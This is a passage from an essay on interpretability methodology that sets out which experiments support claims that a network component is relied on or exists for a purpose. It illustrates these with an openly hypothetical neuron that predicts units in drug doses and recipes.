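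| The model relies on it | Ablating it raises the loss on all the text the claim covers, including text where the model does badly | Matched components again, on the same text | The loss stays the same or falls, in a test large enough to detect a rise and with backups disabled |
| It exists because it does X | X lowered the loss while the component formed, and removing that benefit from training prevents or weakens it | A training run that loses an equal amount of unrelated text | It forms just as well without the benefit |

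The rows are not ordered so that each claim requires the ones before it. A component that the model relies on must contribute to some behaviour, but a researcher can establish the reliance without knowing what the component computes. A component can also exist because of something it no longer does, which may be true of the class-selective neurons in ResNet-50.

Untrained networks appear in only two rows because finding a response in an untrained network doesn't refute the claim that the response exists. It does count against the claim that training taught the network to respond. Similarly, if a method finds an equally good algorithm in random weights, that counts against the method. Gathering the evidence in the last row takes the most resources, since few people can retrain a large model. This is a reason to make the claim less often rather than to accept weaker evidence for it.

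### A label that has to be weakened

Suppose an automated method labels a neuron in a language model "supplies the unit in drug doses". The passages that activate it most are all like "ibuprofen 200", with "mg" as the next token. The results that follow are invented.

On new text, the neuron is active on 92 percent of the numbers in drug doses, 88 percent of the numbers in recipes, and only 3 percent of years and page numbers. So it responds to quantities in general, and the word "drug" should be removed from its description.

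Swapping the neuron's activation between a dose in milligrams and a dose in millilitres does not change how likely the model is to predict one unit over the other, so the neuron does not supply the specific unit. Replacing its activation with one from a page number lowers the logits of all units by 1.5, while the same test on matched neurons in the same layer changes them by less than 0.1. The claim that the neuron contributes to predicting units therefore still holds, but it makes units in general more likely, and something else determines which one the model predicts.

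Whether the model relies on the neuron depends on the text. Suppose that without the neuron, the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a unit coming next and chooses correctly among the units. If the neuron adds 1.5 to the logit of every unit, that probability rises to 0.818. The loss then falls by 0.492 nats if a unit follows and rises by 1.008 nats if something else does.

| Text | Share of the neuron's activity | How often a unit follows | Mean helpfulness (nats) |
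|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 60% | 95% | 0.417 |
| Recipes | 40% | 40% | −0.408 |
| Both | 100% | 73% | 0.087 |

Recipes contain many phrases such as "2 eggs", where the neuron makes the model's predictions worse. Averaged over recipes and text about drug doses, the neuron helps a little, so training would keep it. But the claim that the model relies on the neuron to predict units is true only for drug doses and for the average.

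Finally, the researcher retrains the model with the units in drug doses excluded from the loss. No neuron of this kind forms, although one does form in a control run that excludes the same number of random tokens. This supports the claim that the neuron exists because it helps with drug doses. The word "drug" therefore belongs in the explanation of why the neuron exists, even though it was wrong as a description of what the neuron responds to. Without retraining the model, the researcher would have had to leave that explanation out.

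### Whether this only renames the dispute

A critic could say that the mixed view relabels the old disagreement. Causal-role and selected-effect theorists can accept the table and still disagree about which of its claims someone makes by using the word "function" without qualification.

The critic is right about the word "function". But people who accept the table can agree on what the "utions" weight does and why it persists, and no further experiment on the weight depends on whether they call its effect a function.

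The choice of word does matter when somebody counts functions or draws a conclusion from the word. In the sample of virtual weights from the tiny language model, about 87 percent "have a function" if any effect counts, but only about 48 percent do if the effect must be helpful. A claim that a head is malfunctioning needs evidence from the table's last row, even if the rest of the paper is about activity.

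Defenders of the mixed view can therefore ask writers to name the claim and avoid using the word on its own wherever the rows differ. This may not be enough, since ENCODE's paper defined "functional element" precisely and many readers still took the 80 percent to mean something else.
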